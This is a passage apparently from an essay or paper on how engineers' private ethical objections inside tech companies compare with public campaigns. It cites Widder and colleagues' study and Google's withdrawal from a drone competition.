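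Private successes may also differ in kind from public ones. A manager can accept a quiet objection without appearing to give in, particularly if the engineer presents it as a practical problem, as a researcher in Widder and colleagues' study did by blaming a shortage of staff. Campaigners often go public only after private objections have failed, so public disputes may mostly be those in which managers had already decided to resist. Google's withdrawal from the drone competition could have begun with an engineer's complaint, a lawyer's doubts or an executive's own judgment, but the public account mentions only an ethics review.
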